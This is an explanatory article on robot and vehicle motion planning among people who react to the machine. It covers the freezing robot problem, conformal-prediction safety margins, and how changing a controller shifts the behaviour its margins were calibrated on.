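# Safe motion planning among agents that respond to the planner

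## Planning a safe path among agents that respond

Motion planning is the branch of robotics concerned with how a robot or vehicle should move to reach a goal without hitting anything. A planner needs little more than a map to avoid walls and parked cars, but to avoid people, cyclists and other vehicles it also needs an estimate of where each of them will be over the next few seconds. That estimate is hard to make because people watch the machine and adjust to it. A pedestrian may step off the kerb on seeing a car slow down, but may stay put if the car keeps its speed. The car's best plan therefore depends on what the pedestrian will do, which in turn depends on the plan.

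Robots have moved among the public since the late 1990s, when the tour guide RHINO drove around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn. Trautman (2017) writes in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* that nearly every study before 2010 assumed that human and robot motion were independent. Many planners still make this assumption.

### A car and a pedestrian

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) uses the running example of a car approaching a pedestrian who may cross the road. The car is the ego agent, whose controller the designer writes. The pedestrian is a non-ego agent, which moves in the same scene but outside the designer's control. A non-ego agent is reactive if its motion depends on what the ego agent does. Each agent has a policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions, and the car's policy is its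 controller.

At time step $t$ the car has a state $x_t$ (its position and velocity) and takes an action $u_t$ (acceleration and steering). The pedestrian has a state $y_t$. Engineers can model the car's own motion well. For the pedestrian they have a choice between two forms:

$$\text{non-interactive: } y_{t+1} = f(y_t, \nu_t) \qquad\qquad \text{reactive: } y_{t+1} = f(y_t, x_t, u_t, \nu_t)$$

The noise $\nu_t$ stands for the pedestrian's intentions, which the car cannot observe. In the non-interactive form, the car does not appear on the right-hand side, so the pedestrian's possible futures and their probabilities stay the same whether the car brakes hard or accelerates.

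Suppose that in a set of recordings, three in ten pedestrians stepped into the road, and most of the cars were slowing down. The non-interactive model predicts that three in ten will step out in front of a new car, whatever its speed. The reactive model predicts one rate for a car that slows and another, probably lower, for a car that holds its speed. However, the recordings contain good evidence only about cars that slow.

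In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) state the non-interactive assumption that the car's actions and resulting path do not change the distribution of the other agents' trajectories. They expect this to hold approximately if the car drives conservatively enough not to disturb pedestrians. That seems reasonable when the car has plenty of space, but much less so at a busy crossing, where it gets through only if somebody waits for it.

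### Predict, then plan

A planner built on the non-interactive form works in two stages. First, a trajectory predictor estimates the pedestrian's future positions $\hat y_{t+1}, \hat y_{t+2}, \dots$ from the observed ones. The simplest predictor assumes that people keep walking at their current speed and in their current direction. Lindemann and colleagues use a recurrent neural network trained on recorded trajectories.

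The second stage is usually model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short future plan under constraints. At time $t$ the controller solves

$$\min_{u_t, u_{t+1}, \dots} J(x,u) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{\tau+1} = f_X(x_\tau, u_\tau), \qquad c(x_\tau, \hat y_\tau) \ge m_\tau$$

for the steps $\tau$ within its horizon. Here $f_X$ is the model of the car's motion and $J$ is a cost, for example for slow progress or harsh braking. The distance constraint uses a function such as $c(x,y) = \lVert x - y \rVert - 0.5$, the gap between car and pedestrian minus the smallest gap the designer permits. The safety margin $m_\tau$ is extra distance to allow for prediction error. One way to set it is conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a bound that holds for a new case with a chosen probability. The controller carries out the first action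 of the plan, observes the scene again and solves the problem afresh.

Replanning weakens the independence assumption but does not remove it. If the pedestrian stops because the car kept going, the car observes the stop and accounts for it in the next plan. But each plan still assumes that the car cannot affect the pedestrian's future motion, so the controller reacts to the pedestrian's responses only after they happen. This design is still common, and *NavThinker* (2026) describes many current systems that pass the output of a separately trained predictor to the planner as a fixed input.

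According to Trautman, such a planner can become overcautious if it underestimates how much people will cooperate, or overaggressive if it overestimates their cooperation.

### The freezing robot problem

The overcautious failure has a name. In the freezing robot problem, a planner in a busy scene finds every forward path unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. One cause is what Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds*, call an uncertainty explosion. A standard predictor of the Kalman filter type carries a covariance $\Sigma$, a measure of the spread of its estimate, and without new measurements that spread grows at each predicted step:

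$$\Sigma_{t+1} = A\,\Sigma_t A^\top + F W F^\top$$

where $A$ is the motion model and the second term adds the effect of random accelerations. A few seconds ahead, the regions where each walker might be have swollen into one another and no gap remains between them.

This suggests an obvious cure, namely better predictions. Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause argued in 2010 that it cannot work in general, and Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, sets the argument out in full. Let $f^R$ be a candidate path for the robot, $f^1, \dots, f^n$ the paths of $n$ people, and $z_{1:t}$ the observations so far. The planner looks for the path with the lowest expected cost

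$$J(f^R \mid z_{1:t}) = \int c(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n)\; p(f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z_{1:t})\; df^1 \cdots df^n$$

where $c$ now denotes the length of the path plus penalties for collisions. Now grant the planner perfect foresight. The probability density collapses onto the true tracks $\bar z^1, \dots, \bar z^n$, and the expected cost becomes $c(f^R, \bar z^1, \dots, \bar z^n)$. The robot has to thread its way through tracks that are already drawn on the floor. Each further person adds a track and removes none, so the cheapest path can only become more expensive, and in a fixed area the free space eventually runs out. Uncertainty makes matters worse by spreading each track over more of the floor. The cost under perfect foresight is therefore a lower bound on what any planner of this kind can achieve, and in a dense crowd the bound itself is already too high.

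Even when only a few people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner that knows their paths exactly will send it all the way around them, although they would have parted to let it through. In one of Trautman's cafeteria trials, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way.

The argument assumes that the human tracks stay the same whatever the robot does. The bound no longer applies if $p(f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z_{1:t})$ is replaced with a joint density $p(f^R, f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z_{1:t})$, in which the robot is one more participant that both gives and receives room, because the human tracks then vary with the robot's path. Accurate independent predictions are still enough below a certain crowd density, as Trautman acknowledges, but the proof does not establish what that density is.

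Trautman tested the idea over 488 runs in a Caltech dining hall at busy hours. According to the counts reproduced in Trautman and Patel's *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, the planner without a model of cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, and the best planner with one was unsafe in 19% of 108. Above 0.8 people per square metre, every planner failed consistently. The crowd differed from run to run, but the gap is wide and persists among runs at similar densities. The experiment supports modelling cooperation in practice. Since none of the planners had perfect foresight, it does not test the stronger theoretical claim, which rests on the proof.

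*Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) qualifies the 2010 argument by showing that a robot can often avoid freezing if it predicts where pedestrians will block it. The robot tracks the pedestrians in view, picks out those whose headings could block its path, and draws a zone around their predicted positions a short time ahead. It then turns by the smallest angle that avoids the zone. In the paper's difficult scenarios, this cut the rate of freezing by more than 80% compared with earlier methods. The method was designed to reduce freezing at densities of up to about one person per square metre without assuming that people cooperate. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues accept that beyond some density freezing is hard to avoid altogether unless people help, so the 2010 argument stands.

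Frozone achieves this partly by steering the robot behind pedestrians, or by leaving enough space in front of them that, under its model of walking, their motion does not change. The robot therefore prefers actions for which the non-interactive form is nearly true. This requires somewhere else to go, and a car in a single lane can do little except brake.

A planner can also be too cautious when a path is open. *MPPI Planning with Gaussian-Based Human Cost Function for Social Navigation* (2026) tested a form of MPC that compares many randomly varied plans. The planner had no collisions in 300 trials, but the share of runs that timed out rose from 7% to 59% as the crowds grew denser. Its cost function favoured plans with little forward progress, so the robot waited for the crowd to clear. The paper distinguishes this from classical freezing, in which no collision-free path exists at that moment,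 although both delay the robot.

### Counting on others to yield

To keep a car from stopping at every kerb, its designer might program the planner to assume that pedestrians wait for cars that keep their speed. Most pedestrians do, but one who is looking at a phone does not, and by the time the car detects this it may be too close to stop.

Trautman raises this danger against modelling interaction with a conditional density $p(f^1, \dots, f^n \mid z_{1:t}, f^R)$, which predicts the crowd given the robot's path. If the density encodes the belief that everyone gives way, the planner in effect assumes that the robot controls the crowd, which makes the robot aggressive and possibly dangerous. The fault lies in that belief, since a conditional density can also give weight to people who do not yield. The reactive form of the dynamics is itself conditional on the car.

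His own joint model predicts cooperation at first, but observations can override this. As the robot nears someone who is not making room, the prediction shifts and the robot goes around them. This correction takes time and distance. A robot at walking pace usually has enough of both, but a car at 50 km/h may not.

Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), a well-known rule, also assumes that agents cooperate, and it divides the work of avoiding a collision between them. Derajić (2026) points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that ORCA's guarantee requires every agent to apply the same rule, which pedestrians and human drivers do not do.

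In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026), 80 participants, working two at a time, built towers of blocks in a cramped workspace while a robot drove between the tables. The robot ran the same MPC with five treatments of human motion, from ignoring people to CoHAN, a planner that optimises human and robot paths together on the assumption that both cooperate. Participants often did not return the robot's cooperation, and performance suffered. The cooperative models tested did not improve on simpler baselines, and lower average prediction error did not reliably lead to better navigation.

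The difference in settings may explain why these results seem to conflict with those from the dining hall. Stratton and colleagues studied two people who each had a task to finish in a tight space with little room to yield, while Trautman studied a dense crowd in which people constantly had to make way for one another. Willingness to yield probably varies with the place and the task, so a designer has to measure it before relying on it.

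### Three timescales of response

People respond to a vehicle over three spans of time, and a planner that copes with one of them may still miss the others.

Within a single encounter, agents respond in seconds. In Trautman's pedestrian recordings, for example, a group walking abreast is projected to continue straight, but once an oncoming walker comes into view, they all shift to open a gap. In the reactive form, the function $f$ stays the same, and the pedestrian's next state changes because $x_t$ and $u_t$ have changed. To anticipate such responses, the planner needs a response model, which describes how a non-ego agent's motion depends on the ego agent's states and actions.

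People learn between encounters. Someone who meets the same delivery robot every morning finds out that it always stops, and begins to walk in front of it. The robot's controller hasn't changed, but $f$ has, because it now includes what that person remembers. To control for learning, Stratton and colleagues mirrored the robot's route from one trial to the next and balanced the order in which participants met the five treatments. This is right for comparing predictors, but it leaves the size of the learning effect unknown.

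Updating the ego agent's controller can change how other agents behave, even if they have learned nothing. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a car that allows for a pedestrian straying up to 2 metres from the predicted path. The recorded runs show that pedestrians stray less than this, so the engineers reduce the margin. The car now drives closer or faster, so the pedestrians face different values of $x_t$ and $u_t$ and move differently, even though $f$ is unchanged. The recordings that seemed to justify the smaller margin show how people reacted to the old controller. This is an endogenous distribution shift, a change in the others' behaviour caused by a change in the ego agent's controller.

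Their analysis keeps $f$ fixed from one update to the next, so it covers the effect of the update but not what people learn in the meantime. On a real street both happen together, so an operator who finds pedestrians behaving differently a month after a software release cannot tell from that observation alone whether the new controller caused the change or the pedestrians got used to the cars.

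## Why a changed controller can invalidate a safety margin

Conformal prediction computes a safety margin from the predictor's errors on recorded runs, with a stated probability that the margin is large enough. That probability holds only if the next run is generated the same way as the recorded ones. A new controller can break this condition even when the street and the people on it stay the same.

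### From recorded errors to a margin

Most planners of this kind use split conformal prediction. The engineers split their recordings in two, train the predictor on one part and set the other aside as calibration data. The rest takes four steps:

1. Give each of the $K$ calibration runs an error score, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. For a pedestrian's path it can be the largest distance between the true and the predicted position at any time in the run, $R^{(i)} = \max_t \lVert y_t^{(i)} - \hat y_t^{(i)} \rVert$.
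2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a failure probability $\varepsilon$ and compute the rank $p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Take the score at that rank as the bound $C$.

A new run with score $R^{(0)}$ then satisfies

$$P\big(R^{(0)} \le C\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon .$$

Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*. When we sort the new score together with the $K$ old ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the $K+1$ places, provided the new run is no different in kind from the others. It is therefore among the $p$ smallest, and so no larger than $C$, with probability $p/(K+1)$, which is at least $1-\varepsilon$.

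The proof makes no assumptions about the predictor's accuracy or the shape of the error distribution, so even a poor predictor gets a valid margin, though a wide one. If the scores have a continuous distribution, coverage also stays close to the target, exceeding $1-\varepsilon$ by at most $1/(K+1)$. The method needs at least $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ runs, which is 9 for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. With fewer runs, the required rank would exceed $K$, and the bound would need an error larger than any recorded.

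"No different in kind" means exchangeable, the assumption that reordering the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint probability. Independent runs from a single distribution are exchangeable, but successive moments of one run generally are not, because a pedestrian who is off the predicted path now will probably still be off it a tenth of a second later. Each run therefore counts as one data point, however long it lasts.

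### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The probability in this guarantee is an average over calibration sets as well as over new runs. If many teams each recorded their own runs, computed their own margin and tried it on one new run, at least 90% of the trials would succeed across all the teams. But an operator has only one set of recordings and uses the resulting margin on every journey. If the pedestrians in those recordings happened to be unusually predictable, the operator uses too small a margin every time.

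Statisticians know how much coverage varies from one calibration set to the next. For independent runs with continuous scores, the coverage that a given set delivers follows a beta distribution, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

$$\text{coverage} \sim \text{Beta}(K+1-l,\; l), \qquad l = \lfloor (K+1)\varepsilon \rfloor .$$

With 99 runs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, coverage follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 85%. With 1,000 runs, coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) calculate in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the averaged guarantee controls only the mean of the coverage distribution,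 whereas the lower tail gives the frequency of bad calibration sets.

An operator who wants a guarantee for the particular calibration set in use can ask for a conditional one, in which coverage is at least $1-\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\beta$ over the draw of the calibration data. This requires setting the margin at a higher-ranked calibration error. With 99 runs, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the beta distribution gives the 95th smallest error instead of the 90th. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues also give a simpler formula, which raises the level from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/2K}$, where $K$ is the number of runs. Here that is about 102%, which is above the maximum of 100%, so 99 runs are too few for this formula.

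Even the conditional guarantee is an average over situations. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population in which the bound always holds for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. This still meets the promised 90% coverage. On a road, that 10% might be the people who start to run when a car comes near.

### The baseline planner

Lindemann and colleagues put these bounds into MPC in 2022, and much of the later work on reactive agents uses their planner as its baseline. The planner requires the predicted gap $c(x_\tau, \hat y_\tau)$ to be at least $C_\tau$, the conformal bound for that prediction step. If the true position is within $C_\tau$ of the predicted one, then

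$$c(x_\tau, y_\tau) \;\ge\; c(x_\tau, \hat y_\tau) - \lVert y_\tau - \hat y_\tau \rVert \;\ge\; C_\tau - C_\tau = 0,$$

so the car keeps the minimum distance from the real pedestrian. The first inequality holds because the gap shrinks by at most one metre for each metre that the pedestrian moves. For other constraints, the planner multiplies $C_\tau$ by the constraint's Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how much an output can change per unit of change in the input.

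A bound has to hold at each of the $T$ steps in a run, so Lindemann and colleagues allow each step a failure probability of only $\varepsilon/T$. The chance of at least one failure is then at most $\varepsilon$, because it can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. Such a small failure probability per step puts each margin close to the largest calibration error. In their first simulation, with 2,000 calibration runs, 20 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each margin is the 1,996th smallest of 2,000 errors. The theorem then gives at least a 95% chance that the car keeps its distance throughout the run, if the optimisation has a solution at every step.

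In that simulation, 498 of 500 test paths stayed inside the predicted regions, well above the guaranteed 95%, mostly because adding up the separate chances gives a cautious estimate. In the second simulation, of a car at an intersection, the planner broke the distance constraint in one of 100 runs. To keep the optimisation solvable there, Lindemann and colleagues let the planner relax the constraint for a penalty, which the theorem does not allow for. More importantly, the pedestrians in both simulations followed paths from a test set collected beforehand, so they could not respond to the car. The results therefore support the statistics but do not show what happens when people react.

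The planner needs exchangeability here. Under the non-interactive assumption, one set of recordings can be used for every controller, even if it comes from a street with no car. Lindemann and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail, for example when a robot comes too close to a pedestrian.

### How a margin changes the errors it came from

Suppose engineers first record runs with a car that keeps no safety margin, as Binny and Dixit do in simulation (*Who Moved My Distribution?*, 2025). The engineers then compute a margin from the predictor's errors about pedestrians' motion and install it. The car now brakes earlier or swings wider, and pedestrians respond to the change. The predictor is the same, but its errors now differ from those used to compute the margin.

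This is the endogenous distribution shift described earlier, a term Binny and Dixit introduced. Installing the margin changes the controller, so the shift can occur even without a new software release, and exchangeability can fail the first time anyone uses the calibrated margin.

Let $Q(m)$ be the margin that would give 90% coverage when the car drives with margin $m$. A margin is large enough if $Q(m) \le m$. The engineers calibrate under an old margin $m_0$ and install $m_1 = Q(m_0)$. They then need to know whether $Q(m_1) \le m_1$, but they have no runs with $m_1$ in place. If nobody reacts to the change, $Q$ is the same for every margin, so $Q(m_1) = Q(m_0) = m_1$ and the new margin is large enough. Otherwise, the engineers face what Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues call a "chicken-and-egg" problem.

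This circularity also arises in teams of cooperating robots, so it does not depend on human psychology. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) gives the example of a controller that keeps the system in a safe set by keeping a function of the state, called a control barrier function, non-negative. The controller needs a margin for the gap between a robot's predicted and actual acceleration. Changing that margin changes the commands, which in turn changes the trajectories on which engineers measured the gap. Cherenson and Panagou conclude that engineers cannot, in general, calibrate such margins offline. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) treats the problem as part of a wider one in statistics, which arises for any agent whose actions influence the data it later observes.

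### An example with 99 errors

Suppose 99 calibration runs have errors of 0.01 m, 0.02 m and so on up to 0.99 m. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the rank is $\lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$, so the margin is 0.90 m.

Suppose a changed controller makes the car pass closer than before and pedestrians dodge it, which adds 0.3 m to every error. The 0.90 m margin then covers only errors that used to be 0.60 m or less, so coverage drops to about 60%. Suppose instead that pedestrians wait at the kerb because the car clearly isn't going to stop. Every error shrinks by 0.3 m, or to zero if it was smaller than that. The margin now covers every error, and 0.60 m would have been enough to keep the original coverage.

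| Effect of the new controller | Errors | Coverage with 0.90 m | Margin needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01–0.99 m | about 90% | 0.90 m |
| Adds 0.3 m | 0.31–1.29 m | about 60% | 1.20 m |
| Removes 0.3 m | 0–0.69 m | 100% | 0.60 m |

The last row is also a fault, because an unnecessary 0.3 m margin around every pedestrian closes gaps the car could have used. In a busy scene, it may leave the car unable to move.

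How much coverage falls depends on how many of the old errors were just below the margin. In the example they are spread thinly, so a shift of 0.3 m lowers coverage by 30 percentage points. If nearly all of them had been between 0.7 and 0.9 m, the same shift would have reduced coverage almost to zero.

### Too small or too large

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian who walks at a steady speed but veers away from the car, more strongly the closer it comes. The predictor leaves out this reaction. Split conformal prediction on runs without any interaction gave a margin of about 0.54 m, but with that margin coverage fell nearly to zero. Two methods that allowed for the reaction settled at margins of about 0.78 m and kept coverage at the 90% target.

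When coverage fails, the operator loses the guarantee, but the car does not necessarily hit anyone. The simulated pedestrian always veers away from the car, and the error score measures only distance, so a step back onto the pavement counts the same as a step into the road.

In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' second simulation, the fixed margin was too large rather than too small. An ego quadcopter flew among five others with a margin of about 1.31 m, set by the first calibration. A method that kept updating the margin reduced it to about 1 m, some 30 cm less, with coverage still above 90%. Coverage never dropped sharply in this test, even when the margin made no allowance for the next change of controller. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters' training, in which every neighbour avoided collisions, so a more careful ego agent was similar to the neighbours they had trained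 with.

Binny and Dixit also found both faults. They calibrated once, on 1,000 runs, and then tested the new controller with simulated vehicles that avoid one another while crossing a circular area. If nothing had shifted, the share of misses would be within about two percentage points of its target, based on the beta distribution.

With two vehicles, when only the ego agent kept a margin, the true position left the predicted region in 0.3% of cases, against a target of at most 15%. The ego agent strayed about five times as far from its reference path as it did without a margin, and in some runs the two vehicles deadlocked. With three vehicles, the true position left the predicted region in 40.4% of cases, against a target of at most 10%.

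The vehicles' paths may explain the difference. In the first test, the other vehicle kept closer to its reference path once the ego agent gave it room (its average deviation fell from 0.12 to 0.08), which probably made it easier to predict. In the second, the others' deviation rose from 0.23 to 0.72. However, all three vehicles adopted margins in that test, so the others were also running new controllers, and the 40.4% does not isolate their response to the ego agent. Collisions remained rare, at 2.3% of runs.

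An engineer who knew only that the controller was about to change could not have predicted which fault would occur. The fault depends on how the other agents respond to the new controller and on which of those responses the predictor already gets right, and recordings made under the old controller show neither. Adding extra margin may not help, because it also changes the controller, and it works only if the prediction errors grow by less than the margin does. For example, a car that hangs back may leave pedestrians unsure whether to cross, and people who hesitate are hard to predict.

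### Changes from outside

Margins also go out of date when conditions change, even if the controller stays the same. People walk differently in the rain, and traffic moves differently at rush hour. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes such as these in traffic density or road visibility. It assumes that the car can observe a quantity that indicates the current conditions. A generative model, trained on recordings from a range of conditions, produces synthetic runs for the observed value. The planner calibrates its margin on those runs, with an allowance for the difference between synthetic and real behaviour.

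This approach suits the weather because the car's controller does not affect whether it rains. Engineers can record runs on one wet day and use them on the next wet day, but they cannot record how pedestrians respond to a controller that no car has used yet. They could in principle treat the margin itself as the observed quantity, but they would first have to drive with many different margins to collect the runs the model needs.

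The two kinds of change can also occur together. If the planner widens its margin because of rain, it has changed the controller, and pedestrians may respond to the wider margin as well as to the rain.

### More data from the old controller

Collecting more runs with the old controller does not fix coverage that is too low under the new one. Suppose the team in the example records 99,999 runs instead of 99, with errors spread evenly over the same metre. The margin is still 0.90 m. Chance variation in coverage under the old controller shrinks from about 3 percentage points to 0.1, but coverage under the new controller, which adds 0.3 m to each error, is still 60%.

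A stricter failure probability does not solve the problem either, because the team needs a margin of 1.20 m and the largest of its original 99 errors is 0.99 m. A margin of 0.99 m would cover only about 70% of the new errors.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the distance between the distributions of old and new errors is at most $d$, a margin set at level $1-\varepsilon+d$ on the old errors still covers a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the new ones, according to a lemma that *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) takes from Barber and colleagues. In the example $d$ is 0.3, so the required level would be 120%, which is impossible. Increasing the number of runs $K$ does not reduce $d$, which depends only on how differently people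 behave around the two controllers.

To restore the guarantee, the team needs either runs with the new controller or a limit on how much the other agents' response can change the errors. Collecting those runs means driving with a margin that the team cannot yet guarantee is safe. Setting the limit requires some knowledge of how strongly the other agents respond.

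## Finding out whether and how strongly others respond

To find out how strongly a pedestrian responds to a car, engineers change the car's controller, keep the rest of the encounter the same, and measure how far the pedestrian's path shifts. Dividing that shift by the size of the controller change gives a sensitivity. Some of the guarantees that still hold after the controller is updated depend on an upper limit on this sensitivity.

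### Matched encounters

The measurement takes five steps:

1. Choose an encounter and fix the place, the starting positions, the pedestrian's task and the state of any traffic lights.
2. Choose two versions of the controller that differ in one respect, such as commanded speed.
3. Run the encounter with each version, in random order.
4. Compare the pedestrian's two paths at every time step and find the largest distance between them.
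5. Divide that distance by the change in the command.

If $y_t$ and $y'_t$ are the pedestrian's positions under commanded speeds $v$ and $v'$, the sensitivity in this pair of runs is

$$s = \frac{\max_t \lVert y_t - y'_t \rVert}{\lvert v - v' \rvert} .$$

For example, a delivery robot passes a pedestrian at 1.5 m/s in one run and at 1.0 m/s in the other, and the pedestrian's two paths are never more than 0.2 m apart. The sensitivity of the pedestrian's path to the robot's speed is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 m per m/s. If the sensitivity never exceeded 0.4 in any encounter or for any change of speed, 0.4 would be a Lipschitz constant of the response, and slowing the robot by another 0.1 m/s would shift any pedestrian's path by at most 4 cm.

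Comparing positions at the same moment counts a delay as a difference in position. Someone who walks the same line at 1.4 m/s but sets off half a second later is 0.7 m behind throughout the walk. A safety margin needs this comparison because it is based on prediction errors, which are also measured between positions at the same moment.

People never walk exactly the same way twice, so engineers also need to compare pairs of runs with the same controller. If those pairs typically differ by 0.15 m, most of the 0.2 m in the example may be ordinary variation. Small changes in the command make this worse, because dividing the same 0.15 m by a change of 0.05 m/s gives an apparent sensitivity of 3 m per m/s. In a simulator, engineers can avoid the problem by using the same random numbers in both runs, but they then measure only the response that somebody programmed.

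It also helps to script the ego agent's motion. If its controller reacts to people, the pedestrian influences the command, and the ratio then mixes the two directions of influence. Chen, Jiang and Guo (2018), in *Pedestrian-Robot Interaction Experiments in an Exit Corridor*, had a robot move back and forth across a corridor on a preset course while 11 people walked towards the exit. Its top speed was 0.2 m/s in some runs and 0.8 m/s in others. People walked more slowly when the robot was present, and more slowly still when it moved fast. Since the robot did not react to them, their behaviour cannot have affected its speed.

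Some responses are choices, and no single ratio between the change in a person's path and the change in the car's speed describes them. A hesitant pedestrian may step out in front of a car doing 30 km/h but wait for one doing 31 km/h. That difference of less than 0.3 m/s leaves the pedestrian's two paths metres apart, and the ratio is even larger if a smaller difference changes the decision. Engineers can instead measure how the share of people who step out varies with the car's speed. This takes many people at each speed, but the share changes gradually if people differ in what they consider safe.

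### The largest ratio in a sample

A guarantee must be based on the largest sensitivity that can occur, and the obvious estimate of it is the largest measured ratio. Ordinary variation can inflate this estimate. Without that variation, the estimate tends to be too low, because no measured ratio can exceed the true maximum and few samples include the maximum itself.

Suppose one encounter in a hundred involves a person who responds at 2 m per m/s, while everyone else responds at 0.4 or less. A team that runs 50 matched encounters has a 61% chance of meeting no such person, and would then report 0.4. It would need about 300 encounters for a 95% chance of meeting at least one. Even then, the sample covers only the distances, speeds and places the team tried.

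The largest of $n$ ratios supports a weaker statement, which covers most encounters rather than all of them as a Lipschitz constant must. If the next matched encounter is exchangeable with the recorded ones, its ratio exceeds the largest so far with probability at most $1/(n+1)$, or about 2% for 50 encounters, by the same argument as in conformal prediction.

Testing more people is more informative than testing the same people again. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a driving-simulator experiment with 63 drivers, in which differences between drivers accounted for 52–77% of the variance in the main outcomes. Ten people with twenty encounters each therefore provide much less information than 200 independent encounters.

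### Shared causes in driving logs

It is difficult to measure how pedestrians respond to cars from driving logs without experiments, even with millions of kilometres of recordings, because cars and pedestrians often react to the same things.

Suppose pedestrians at a crossing watch the traffic light and ignore the cars. The log contains 100 approaches by cars on red and 100 on green. Cars slow down in 90 of the red approaches and 10 of the green ones. Pedestrians step out in 80% of approaches on red and 10% on green, whether or not the car slows down. Over the whole log, they step out in front of 73% of the cars that slow down and 17% of those that don't. An analyst who overlooked the light would conclude that slowing down causes pedestrians to step out, although it has no effect here.

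Comparing only approaches made under the same traffic light state removes the error, but only if the log records the light. The log won't record everything that affects both the car and the person, such as a crossing guard's wave. The person can also influence the car, since many cars slow down because someone has already stepped out. Learned models can be used to measure how much the prediction for a person changes with the car's plan, but a model trained only on logs learns these same associations.

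Waymo's recordings show how hard such data are to interpret. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of a driver cutting in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of a driver cutting in ahead of a human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 m ahead of the Waymo and 9.57 m ahead of human drivers. Among cases at similar speeds, the difference was almost as large (7.51 m against 9.25 m).

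Drivers may be taking advantage of a car they expect to give way, but Waymo cars also keep longer gaps to the vehicle ahead, which Alhuraish and colleagues acknowledge may create the space for such cut-ins. The cars cutting in were also typically faster than the car behind them, by a median of 6.9 km/h when that car was a Waymo and 3.8 km/h when it had a human driver. A faster car pulls away after entering, so a short gap is less dangerous. Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. For the Waymo, the median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 m, which is larger than the median gap on entry. This should be impossible if the lane change includes the moment of entry.

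What the planner should do depends on which reading is correct. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend at least 2 m of extra distance. If long gaps let drivers cut in, the extra distance will cause more cut-ins, which would be an endogenous distribution shift.

*Beyond behavioural change* (2024) examined a similar finding, that people follow automated cars more closely than human-driven ones. Using a large set of recordings from Lyft's automated cars, it tested three explanations other than a change in the drivers' own habits: the recordings captured different traffic situations, automated cars drive less variably, and automated cars differ in other driving characteristics. All three contributed. For a planner's designer, only the difference in situations is an artefact. If people follow closely because the car ahead drives steadily, they are responding to its controller, and a less steady controller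 would not produce the same effect.

### People around robots

The cafeteria trials described earlier are the best-known evidence that people cooperate with a robot, but they did not measure how strongly people respond to it. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013) sent a robot along a 6 m route between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. They counted a run as unsafe if an operator stopped the robot because it had come within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The noncooperative planner was unsafe in 63% of its runs and the best cooperative planner in 19%. A simpler cooperative planner, which did not model where people were heading, was unsafe in 28% of its 89 runs.

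Trautman and colleagues attribute the gap in unsafe runs to the cooperative robot engaging with the crowd, which led people to cooperate, while the noncooperative robot crept along the walls. That is plausible, but a count of unsafe runs cannot distinguish the effect of people making room from that of the robot choosing better routes. Comparing the paths of people who met each planner would give better evidence of whether they made room.

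The crowds were not matched either, because the noncooperative planner faced more dense ones. If the best cooperative planner had faced the same mix of densities, and had failed at its observed rate for each, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs instead of 19%. That is still only half the noncooperative planner's rate, but the estimate relies on just five runs at the two highest densities. The correction is also imperfect because the team averaged density over each run, and the crowd thins out if a robot waits long enough, which lowers the average.

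The robot's appearance also affected how people responded. It was originally a camera on a pole with a laptop on top, and diners barely noticed it when the room was busy. People responded well after the team gave it roughly the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. A sensitivity measured with one robot body may therefore not hold for a different body running the same software.

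A hallway study by Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, is a better example of matched encounters with different controllers. Each of 45 participants walked back and forth along a hallway 2 m wide while a robot came the other way. The robot used five versions of MPC, in an order balanced across participants. One version only moved the robot towards its goal and avoided collisions. The others were also designed to signal either the robot's destination or the side on which it would pass.

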